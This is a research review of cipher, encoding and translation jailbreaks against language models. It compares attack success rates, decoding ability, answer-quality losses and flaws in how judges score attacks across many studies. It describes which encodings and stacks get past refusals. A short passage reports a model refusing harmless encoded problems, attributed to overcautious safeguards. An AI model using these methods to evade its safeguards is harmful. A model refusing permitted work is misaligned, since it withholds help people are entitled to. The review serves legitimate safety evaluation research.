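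With a single prompt, the comprehension rate was 25% of requests for GPT-3.5 and about 94% for both Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Comprehension rose with model size within the Claude and Llama families, but it was lower for GPT-4o than for GPT-4. The table gives success rates pooled over all eight models.

| Form of answer | Single prompt: all requests | Single prompt: understood | Conversation: all requests | Conversation: understood |
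|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 21.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% | 26.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 20.2% | 38.6% | 23.7% | 54.1% |

Asking for an enciphered answer barely changed the success rate over all requests. Among the requests that the models understood, however, it raised success by about 70% in single prompts and doubled it in conversations. Both results make sense if the cipher roughly halved comprehension, which would cancel the gain in compliance. Assuming that all the successes came from understood requests, the models understood about 95% of single prompts that asked for a plain answer and 52% of those that asked for an enciphered one.

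If a cipher reduces comprehension less in later models, it should become more dangerous unless those models also get better at refusing. Gibbs and colleagues draw this conclusion, but their filter may exaggerate the effect. Stronger models probably account for more of the requests that were understood with the cipher, so the two groups may contain different mixtures of models. The researchers also ran each prompt only once and counted incomprehensible output as a failure to understand, even though a model might understand a request, or try to refuse it, and then garble the cipher.

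Comprehension seems to play a similar role in the conversations. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked when split across several messages also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt. On Claude 3 Opus, 42% of the successful attacks worked only when split and 8% only as a single prompt. A weaker model may lose track of a split request that a stronger one can put back together.

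### Translation from 2023 to 2026

Translating requests into languages with little training text was one of the simplest attacks on GPT-4. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, translated the replies back and labelled them by hand.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
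|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

At least one of the four low-resource languages worked for 79% of the requests. The figure was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. Many unclear replies only identified the language or translated the request into English.

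These results gave good reason to worry that better multilingual models would be more vulnerable to translated requests. GPT-4 complied with 86% of the Hmong requests to which it gave a clear response. If a later model had understood every Hmong request and complied at the same rate, the success rate in Hmong would have tripled. But translation alone has become much less effective on the commercial models tested since then.

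*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. It kept only the 47 requests whose translations scored highest for quality. When these were sent as single prompts, only DeepSeek-V3 answered more than 10% of them, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, GPT-4 had complied with 53% of a different list of requests in isiZulu.

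Poor comprehension does not explain the low rates. In conversations of several messages, the same models gave harmful answers in 42–71% of cases in Kiswahili and 60–78% in Afrikaans, so they could read these languages and write harmful text in them. Rates in English were similar, at 53–84%, so most of the effect came from the multi-message format and little, if any, from the language.

Marx and Dunaiski also had native speakers correct the translations and continue the conversations themselves. The success rate rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in isiXhosa and isiZulu and by 20 in Afrikaans. They attribute these gains to better translation, but the rate also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. Much of the gain may come from the speakers' ability to adapt to each reply.

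Translation into a better-resourced language can even make attacks less harmful. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared English and Korean versions of prompts about national security and public safety on 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a severity-weighted scale of harmful content from 0 to 100, the Korean versions scored about 10 points lower on average, although Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 235B showed little or no drop. Some prompts contained encoded text, which the translators decoded, translated and re-encoded, so a few Korean prompts stacked an encoding on a translation. The average does not isolate the effect of these stacked prompts.

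Part of the difference reflects how people wrote the attacks. When Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak techniques and left only the direct request, asking in Korean still slightly lowered the scores of closed models but raised those of open models. The techniques may have worked best in English, the language they were designed for.

The language gap persists in some models. A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), finds that studies consistently report weaker safety in languages with fewer resources. One of them, a 2026 study of 12 Indic languages, found that safety declined steadily as resources did. Small open models can still have very large gaps, as Ivanova found with Qwen2.5-14B. The gap has narrowed most clearly in commercial models, whose developers may have added more multilingual safety training.

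### Separating capability from safety training

Stronger models are usually newer, and their developers have had more time to train them against known attacks. This extra safety training can hide a risk that comes from capability. It can also make capability look protective when the training is what blocked the attacks.

Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 in 2023. When Yong and colleagues used it on the June version of GPT-4 that year, it succeeded on 0.19%, and the model refused nearly all the rest. The two studies used different lists of requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had added safety measures against the attack. GPT-4 could read Base64 but had apparently learned to refuse requests written in it, as mismatched generalization predicts when safety training expands to cover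 a new kind of input.

Models that can decode the same encoding also differ greatly in how often they refuse. Nguyen and colleagues measured these success rates for single encodings on the same 125 requests.

| Encoding | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0% | 52.8% |
| ROT13 | 0% | 45.6% |
| Leetspeak | 0% | 44.0% |
| Caesar cipher | 0.8% | 54.4% |
| Word reversal | 1.6% | 56.0% |

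Both are reasoning models from early 2025, and Claude recovered 98% of single-cipher requests in the same study, so poor decoding is unlikely to explain its low rates. Safety training is a more plausible explanation. The way the researchers selected these requests may have favoured Claude, but would not by itself produce a gap of around 50 percentage points.

Differences in safety training could also explain why GPT-4o resisted bijection learning slightly better than GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues note that they used an August 2024 release of GPT-4o with stronger safety tuning. TAP, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, had a 94% success rate on an early release in previous work, but only 34% on the August release.

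#### Evidence that stronger models resist better

Several comparisons count against the idea that capability increases exposure. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, role-play attacks in plain English worked better on the weaker model. AIM succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4. Another popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% and 50%, and a harmful system prompt on 88% and 53%. GPT-3.5 could understand these attacks, so its limited ability did not protect it. For both models, at least one of the attacks worked on every request, so greater capability changed which attacks worked but did not stop an attacker who could try them all.

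Familiar encodings can follow the same pattern. The share of requests that succeeded with at least one of the 11 older encodings fell from 39.7% on Claude 3 Haiku to 27.8% on Opus and 20.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the stronger models should decode at least as well. The share rose from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o. A plausible explanation is that Anthropic's safety training had covered these encodings better in its larger models, but the results alone cannot confirm this.

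Comparing two models from the same family and generation is a fairer test of size. In the LACE experiment by Handa and colleagues, word substitution alone worked much more often on Llama 3.1 8B than on the 70B version, although the two decoded similar shares of the requests. The smaller model also complied more often with unencoded requests, so much of the gap reflects weaker refusals in general.

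Huang and colleagues also cite two 2024 papers, by Ren and colleagues and by Howe and colleagues, which argue that scaling can improve results on safety benchmarks even without better defences. This is compatible with the bijection results, because a larger model may recognise more harmful requests in ordinary text and still be vulnerable to harmful requests written in a code that a smaller model cannot read.

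A cleaner experiment would give models of several sizes the same safety training and measure how often each one complies with the encoded requests it decodes. If that rate stayed the same as size increased, any rise in attack success would come from better decoding. If the rate fell, larger models would be better at extending their refusals to encoded requests, and attack success would rise only if the improvement in decoding outweighed the fall in compliance.

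### What current models can decode

Models have become so much better at decoding that many older comparisons describe a limit that has largely disappeared. In 2023, GPT-3.5 could not hold a conversation in a Caesar cipher. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues told o4-mini how to decode each text, and it recovered 98–100% of requests under eight of the nine single ciphers they tried. The ninth was the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a keyword. The model recovered 45% of those requests, and the attack succeeded on 15%.

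The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes a much harder task, deciphering text without being given the key. Carter Church, an AI engineer who knew little about code-breaking, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The text was two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, and the model took six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October 2026 that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Other code-breakers had used Anthropic's models.

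A model that can break an unknown cipher over several hours may still make mistakes decoding a stack within one reply if it has to answer quickly or without tools. Tomokiyo also says that some ciphers with little related material remain unsolved. Still, given enough time, a model that can recover an unknown historical key should have little difficulty with a few standard ciphers and written instructions.

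In the two-factor model, this pushes the recovery rate towards one, so attack success depends almost entirely on whether the model refuses the decoded request. For the Vigenère attack, dividing the success rate by the recovery rate gives a compliance rate of about 34%. If a model decoded every such request and complied at that rate, the attack's success rate would rise from 15% to 34%. If it instead refused decoded requests as reliably as Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused those in Base64, the success rate would fall to nearly zero.

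## How much answer quality survives encoding

Even when a model answers an encoded request instead of refusing, the answer may be vague, incoherent or wrong. A model working through a difficult cipher might make mistakes it would not make in plain English. An extra layer of encoding could therefore raise the attack success rate while making each successful answer less useful.

Yong and colleagues' translation attack on GPT-4 is an early example. They published the beginning of one answer to a request in Scots Gaelic. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 the same request and read three complete answers. All three began much like the published one, but none contained useful information.

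Souly and colleagues built a grader, StrongREJECT, that rates the quality of a response as well as checking for refusal:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the response is from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to 0–1. A response rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.375, whereas a judge that checks only for refusal would count it as a full success. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, a simple search for refusal phrases overestimated the score by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01. Researchers still use the grader, for example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026).

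A poor answer could mean that the model was still partly reluctant or that the jailbreak had made it less able. To test ability alone, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, and to harmless MMLU questions sent to GPT-4o. Refusal should not matter in either setting. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusal in ordinary models tended to lower performance the most. In the first version of the study, some jailbreaks cut GPT-4's MMLU score from 78% to 35%, even after the researchers excluded responses that chose no valid option. Huang and colleagues saw similar losses with ciphers taught in the prompt.

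Encodings seem especially prone to this problem. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a study of fine-tuning attacks, many attacks that used ciphers or low-resource languages scored much lower on StrongREJECT than their refusal rates would suggest. If this happened because the models handled the encodings poorly, the same attacks would become more dangerous as models improved.

### The jailbreak tax

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and checking harmful instructions takes expertise that most judges lack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention dangerous subjects, and the model refused most of them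 without further training.

They call the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy.

The baseline comes from the model before refusal training, and jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. The tax therefore measures the quality of the answers from successful attacks, separately from how often attacks succeed.

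The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. PAIR, in which a helper model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school maths by up to 91%. An attack that used a long series of example exchanges caused almost no loss. Attacks with similar success rates often caused very different losses. The loss was about as large for the 405-billion-parameter Llama as for the 8-billion one, and it did not rise clearly with the difficulty of the problems.

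We can infer little about ciphers from these results, because the only encoding among the eight attacks was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. Translation made Llama 3.1 70B lose more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition maths problems.

### Losses on Claude models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and found that more capable models lost much less answer quality. Nineteen of the jailbreaks were ciphers, from Base64 and Morse code to codes that outside testers had invented to attack Anthropic's safeguards. The other nine used techniques such as role-play and injected instructions.

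The questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and came from five science benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond: difficult science questions that require reasoning
- WMDP Bio: mainly biological knowledge
- VCT: virology
- ProtocolQA: laboratory protocols
- CloningScenarios: long problems about DNA cloning

For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions, such as telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. They then calculated

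relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it).

On GPQA Diamond, for example, Haiku 4.5 answered 64.6% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 39.1% on average with one. It therefore lost 39.5% of its baseline accuracy (1 − 39.1/64.6). The same calculation on the other published scores gives the following losses.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio | VCT | ProtocolQA | CloningScenarios | Mean |
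|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 30.2% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 26.8% | 13.7% | 33.8% | 17.6% | 29.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.7% | 10.0% | 20.7% | 11.3% | 27.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 17.8% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 5.8% | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.5% | 5.9% | 11.9% | 4.4% | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 5.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 24.5% | 7.7% |

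The mean loss fell from 33.1% to 7.7%. Most of this drop came from differences between models rather than from extra thinking, since Opus 4.6 lost only 11.4% without it. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

CloningScenarios is the exception. Extra thinking raised Opus 4.6's baseline score there from 75.8% to 97.0% but its jailbroken score only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the relative loss grew.

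Guessing hides part of the loss in weaker models, because a model that cannot read a GPQA question still has a one-in-four chance of choosing the right answer. Measured from that 25% floor, Haiku 4.5 lost about 64% of its baseline performance on GPQA and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 8%, a wider gap than in the uncorrected scores.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage, but the two results need not conflict. The highest jailbreak taxes in their study came from attacks like PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and included no such attacks. If rewriting distorts the question, a more capable target cannot recover what is missing, whereas a cipher keeps all the information for a better decoder to recover.

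### Why stronger models lose less

Success at decoding seems to explain much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and found a correlation of 0.793 between success at decoding and precision on the task. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Quality losses from role-play and injected-instruction jailbreaks dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, then stayed below 10%, while losses from complex-cipher jailbreaks shrank more gradually. The stronger models lost almost no quality with Leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code, but all of them still had difficulty with a few invented codes.

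### What an extra layer costs

Zhu and colleagues did not vary stack depth, so their results don't show how much answer quality drops with each layer. At least two of their ciphers do stack one encoding on another. Opus 4.5 could decode the first, a doubled hexadecimal code, but Haiku 4.5 could not. The second, a word cipher with another encoding over it, remained hard for every model. Some of the other difficult codes had only one layer, so depth is not the only thing that makes a cipher hard.

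Prompt length is a better-measured predictor of the loss. Jailbreaks that added more tokens generally caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. The correlation was 0.59 among ciphers alone and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. An earlier study of older models, *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025), is consistent with this. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled with the Bacon cipher, a simple code that multiplied the number of tokens by about eight, although the cipher's rarity in pretraining data may also have contributed.

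Layers differ in how much length they add. "Feed the cat at noon" has 20 characters, and ROT13 leaves it at 20. Base64 expands it to 28 characters, and a second round of Base64 expands it to 40. Each layer may also need its own decoding instructions, as in SEAL. If length itself causes the loss in answer quality, a stack of encodings that expand the text should lower quality more than an equally deep stack that does not. The correlation does not show that length is the cause, because longer jailbreaks may also be harder in other ways.

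Zhu and colleagues measured how unusual the encoded text looked by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a model to predict, and found no significant relationship with the loss in answer quality. Mismatched generalization, by contrast, implies that unfamiliar text is the main problem for refusal. The features of a disguise that weaken refusal may therefore differ from those that weaken the answer.

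The loss in accuracy also depends on the task. To estimate how much reasoning each benchmark required, Zhu and colleagues compared a model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy under the best prompt that let it reason. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and only one on WMDP Bio. Averaged over all models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The link between how much reasoning a benchmark required and how much accuracy fell was strong for Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models. It was weak for Haiku 4.5, which often failed at decoding and so did badly on every kind of question.

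This pattern suggests that, once a model can read a stack, encoding mainly reduces the quality of answers that take several steps to work out. Decoding may compete with reasoning for the same capacity, as in the overload explanation, or small errors may build up from step to step. Zhu and colleagues did not test either mechanism, and five benchmarks are too few to rule out other differences between the questions as the cause.

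### Reasoning while writing in cipher

A model that receives an encoded question can usually decode it once and then think in plain English. Having to think in the cipher as well is harder. Zhu and colleagues summarise *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) as finding that models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason when they wrote their intermediate steps in it. *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn new languages from a prompt, notes that models had this difficulty even with simple shift ciphers whose rules they had been given.

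This may help explain why the strongest Claude models lost so little. Only six of the 19 ciphers in the Anthropic study required the answer to be disguised as well as the question, and the rest let the model reason and reply in ordinary text. Wei and colleagues' main Base64 attack and bijection learning both require an encoded answer, which may lower answer quality more than encoding the question alone.

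A preliminary test suggests that working in cipher still lowered answer quality in 2026. Zhu and colleagues gave long biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that lacked the usual refusals, and told it to stay in cipher. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% on single questions. The loss was 60.7% with Morse code but only 1.7% with ROT13. The model often slipped back into plain text, so the loss from working entirely in cipher is unknown. Some jailbreaks without a cipher also caused large losses, so the average does not isolate the cipher's effect.

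A low score on encoded questions can also come from refusal. In *Relay-Bench*, Swayne (2026) gave three models harmless problems that combined several tasks, and replaced every word in some of them with an invented code. Claude Opus 4.7 refused all four of the longest encoded problems, which Swayne attributes to overcautious safeguards. Four problems are too few to estimate a refusal rate reliably, but they show why a test of answer quality needs to record refusals separately. Zhu and colleagues calculate accuracy over all the questions, so any refusals would count as lost ability. Nikolić and colleagues exclude unanswered questions.

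### Combining answer quality with attack success

The Anthropic results come from one family of models and from harmless questions, mostly in biology. Zhu and colleagues expect other families to show the same trend and assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, but they tested neither assumption. Answering a multiple-choice question is also easier than writing a complete set of instructions, so the losses could be larger for open-ended requests. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and their losses may be smaller still.

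Zhu and colleagues also measured the loss in accuracy separately from whether each attack gets through, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. A cipher that reduces accuracy by 5% is no use to an attacker if the model refuses the request or a classifier blocks it. The average loss for the attacks that work could therefore be higher or lower than the 7.7% average for all 28.

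Whether another layer helps an attacker depends on both quantities:

useful answers per request = attack success rate × (1 − jailbreak tax).

In the earlier invented example for the two-factor model, a fourth layer raised the success rate against the stronger decoder from 0.42 to 0.46. If that layer also made successful answers more than about 9% less accurate, the attacker would get fewer useful answers than with three layers. This calculation requires a tax measured only on answered questions, as Nikolić and colleagues define it. The relative losses for the Claude models already include failures to decode, so multiplying them by an attack success rate would count those failures twice. No published experiment appears to have measured both success and answer quality on the same stacks as their depth increased.

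## Checks on the tests themselves

A published attack success rate depends on the attack, but also on which prompts the researchers sent and how they scored the replies. Several 2026 studies checked these choices and found errors large enough to change which model looks safest.

### Refusing encoded text whatever it says

A model that refuses 99% of encoded harmful requests may recognise the harm, or it may refuse anything in that format. Sending it harmless requests in the same encoding shows which. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang et al.) ran this check on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, with many of the Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic look-alikes. All four models could decode most of this text. The table shows how often each model refused.

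| Model | Plain text: harmful | Plain text: harmless | Look-alike letters: harmful | Look-alike letters: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Under the encoding, Llama refused all requests, harmful and harmless, while Qwen still distinguished fairly well between the two. Encoded harmful requests alone don't reveal this difference, because the models look almost equally safe on them. Most of Mistral's new refusals under the encoding would have happened whatever the request said, although they make it look much safer.

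These refusal rates overstate how often the models explicitly declined, because the judge's instructions also counted irrelevant replies and echoes of the prompt as refusals. Two other models relabelled a sample of responses; one put 49% of the supposed refusals in those categories, and the other 63%. Leaving out the echoes hardly changed the difference in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests for this encoding.

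The instructions around the encoded text can matter more than the encoding. Zhang and colleagues also sent the requests in plain text, preceded by the usual sentence announcing an encoding. With that sentence alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen's rose only from 11% to 12%, then reached 33% when the text was also encoded. This effect can confound stacking experiments because each extra layer usually adds more decoding instructions.

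Llama's blanket refusal in the table does not extend to every encoding it can read. With Unicode's bold mathematical letters, it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

A test that sends only harmful requests can miss real progress. Tülu 3 has a released version from each of three stages of fine-tuning. Between the first and last stages, refusals of harmful requests written in look-alike letters fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance, while refusals of harmless requests in the same letters fell from 79% to 48%. The model had become much better at telling the two apart, which the harmful requests alone would not have shown.

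Few studies of encoded attacks include this control. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the prompt and found only one that reported how often models rejected harmless transformed requests. In that paper, Handa and colleagues reworded their 50 requests to be harmless but kept the alarming words, then encoded them with five single ciphers. The highest rate of mistaken rejection was 16%, for Gemini 1.5 Flash with word substitution. A later version of the paper reports 40% for gpt-oss-20b with the grid cipher.

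Handa and colleagues did not repeat the control on their layered ciphers. Without it, a drop in attack success with more layers could mean that the model has started refusing the format, even if it can still decode the text.

### Decodings that the model made up

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, looked for confused replies that simpler scoring would count as safe. The study sent 300 harmful requests, in plain text and six altered forms, to five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. It used the three-way scoring described earlier, plus a fourth label for replies too empty or garbled to classify. The table pools the five models and omits the fourth label, which never exceeded 1.4%.

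| Form of request | Harmful answer | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Leetspeak | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |
| Mixed | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |

The mixed form applies leetspeak, then swaps some of the remaining letters for look-alikes and puts the result in a question with emojis. On average, it did no better than leetspeak alone. This is a weak test of stacking, since the second transform changed few letters and the question and emojis could have had their own effects. Results also differed between models. Compared with leetspeak, the mixed form reduced comprehension failures from 16% to 6% on Gemma 3 4B but raised them from 42% to 51% on Llama 3.2 3B.

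Most of the apparent gain in safety came from models failing to understand the requests. In plain text, 343 requests drew a harmful answer, mostly from Mistral 7B. In the mixed form, the models failed to understand 235 of those requests, responded safely to 65 and still gave a harmful answer to 32.

With Base64, the models often replied that they had decoded the request and then answered a harmless one they had made up. Mistral gave a recipe for tomato sauce in one case and instructions for folding a paper aeroplane in another, and Gemma 3 4B planned a pineapple-themed birthday party. These replies would count as jailbreaks under a judge that treats every non-refusal as a success, but as safe under one that checks only for harm.

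Maddula's labels have errors in both directions. A human annotator checked 29 responses labelled as comprehension failures on leetspeak, Base64 and mixed prompts, confirmed 19 and relabelled six as safe, so the table may overstate these failures. It may also understate them, because the scoring counts every short refusal as safe, even though a model can refuse text it cannot read. The study had no harmless control prompts to show how often that happened.

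Generation settings can make a model look safer than it is. A sixth model, gpt-oss-20b, returned nothing for all 300 Base64 prompts, so a score that counted only harmful answers would have given it a perfect result on Base64. Maddula reran 46 prompts from the affected part of the experiment, including 22 that had produced empty replies, without a limit on output length and got text every time. The main results exclude this model.

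### Judges that miscount

Some errors come from the judge. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models and scored the replies twice. The first judge was a rule that counted a reply as a refusal if it was very short or contained a phrase from a fixed list, and counted every other reply as a successful attack. The second was a language model, Phi-4, which read the start of each reply and labelled its content.

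Under the rule, attacks succeeded on 16.8% of prompts for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which would suggest that the newer model was much less safe. Under the content judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed at least 49 refusals that Llama 3.1 had written with curly ones. Those refusals account for about 20 of the 22 percentage points between the two judges' rates for that model. The rule also counted many confused attempts at decoding as successes.

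The content judge's headline rate combines "harmful" replies with "partial" ones, which give incomplete or heavily qualified help. For the obfuscated prompts, which included leetspeak, Base64 and ROT13, the combined rate was 62.3%, the highest of the five kinds of attack and far above the 7.7% for direct requests. But the judge rated only 7.1% of the replies to obfuscated prompts as fully harmful. It also had not been validated against human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

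Niloy and Rahaman also compared attack success with model size. Larger models tended to resist better, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but seven models are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.12). The correlation also covers all five kinds of attack. On obfuscated prompts alone, the combined rate was 60% for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) and 62% for the largest (14 billion). These results give little reason to think that size makes a model more or less vulnerable to encodings.

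Even capable judges disagree about whether an encoded attack has succeeded. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences for models that also take images, four judges scored the same stored replies to an attack that hides the request in code. The attack success rates they measured differed by a factor of two to four, because they disagreed about whether a working program without the harmful part counts as a success. All four measured a lower rate with the defence, so the comparison between defended and undefended models was more reliable than the rates.

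Judges built for another purpose can do worse. *Blind, Not Weak* reports that the guard model WildGuard, used as a judge, wrongly flagged many failed encoding and code attacks as successful. It reacts to harmful intent or wording even when the reply does not complete the task. Zhang and colleagues found that their own binary jailbreak judge flagged 61–70% of replies to harmless plain-text prompts, so they discarded all its results.

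*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the judge's single open-ended verdict with a series of simpler tasks, which would miss some real jailbreaks to avoid counting false ones. So far the evidence for this method comes only from small models.

#### How a judge can create a stacking effect

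Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Both can vary between attacks.

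Suppose an attack actually succeeds on 20% of requests with either one or two layers, and the judge catches 90% of those successes. If the judge also wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes at one layer, the measured rate is 22%. If the second layer produces more garbled or echoed replies, and the judge wrongly counts 25% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 38%. Stacking would then appear to add 16 points even though the true success rate had not changed. To detect this error, researchers need to check the judge's verdicts separately for each number of layers.

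### Two ensembles from one laboratory

Two 2024 papers from the testing company Haize Labs report very different results for unstacked encodings tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same 320 HarmBench requests. In one paper, Huang and colleagues tested 11 older encodings, which together succeeded on 20.9% of requests. The 20 transforms that Huang tested in the other did about as well as the 25 random compositions, which succeeded on 83.8%.

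The first paper used stricter scoring. Both papers used GPT-4o-mini to judge the replies, but the first also had people check them and keep only those that were relevant, specific, factually correct, practical and seriously harmful.

Results from bijection learning suggest how much this review matters, because Huang and colleagues report them before and after it.

| Model | Automated judge alone | After human review |
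|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 87.2% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 59.1% |

The largest cut, on GPT-4o-mini, removed 22% of the apparent successes. Removing the same share from 83.8% would leave about 65%. The number of attempts also differed. If every transform were equally effective, trying 11 instead of 20 would lower 83.8% to about 63%. The drop would be somewhat smaller if some requests are harder than others. Applying both corrections gives roughly 49%, still more than twice 20.9%.

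The rest of the gap may come from the prompts and transforms. Huang's prompts explained each transform with a worked example, included harmless questions and answers, and encoded both the request and the reply. Only six of the 11 earlier encodings are among the 20 transforms, which also include mild changes, such as repeated vowels and stuttering, that leave the text easy to read. People might also have rejected more of these replies than they did for bijection learning. Having the same reviewers score stored replies from both experiments would show how much of the gap comes from judging.

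### What a sound test of stacking needs

Researchers should choose their requests before seeing which ones resist single encodings, which the main SEAL test by Nguyen and colleagues did not do. They should also check that the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published list of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps.

Each request then needs a harmless counterpart, and the model should receive both in several forms:

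- in plain text
- in plain text with the decoding instructions for the full stack
- under each transform alone
- under the full stack

The second form measures the effect of the instructions. Comparing the stack with the best single transform shows whether the extra layers helped.

Every form of a request should get the same number of attempts, each sampled independently. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests gave the model no reason to refuse, but repetition alone accounts for much of a jailbreak's apparent success.

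Tests should separately measure how well a model decodes both harmful and harmless requests at each number of stacked encodings. Zhang and colleagues found that their models decoded both kinds about equally well in 15 of 16 comparisons, so differences in comprehension could not explain why the models refused one kind more often.

The test also needs enough requests. With 100 per condition, Zhang and colleagues could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 15 percentage points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so detecting a five-point gain from an extra layer would take about 900 requests per condition.

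## Tests of models released in 2026

In a large 2026 test, standard encodings almost never worked on their own against two of Anthropic's Claude models. A much smaller study from the same year taught new ciphers to several other models, most of them slightly older, and often got harmful answers. The two studies tested different models with different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other.

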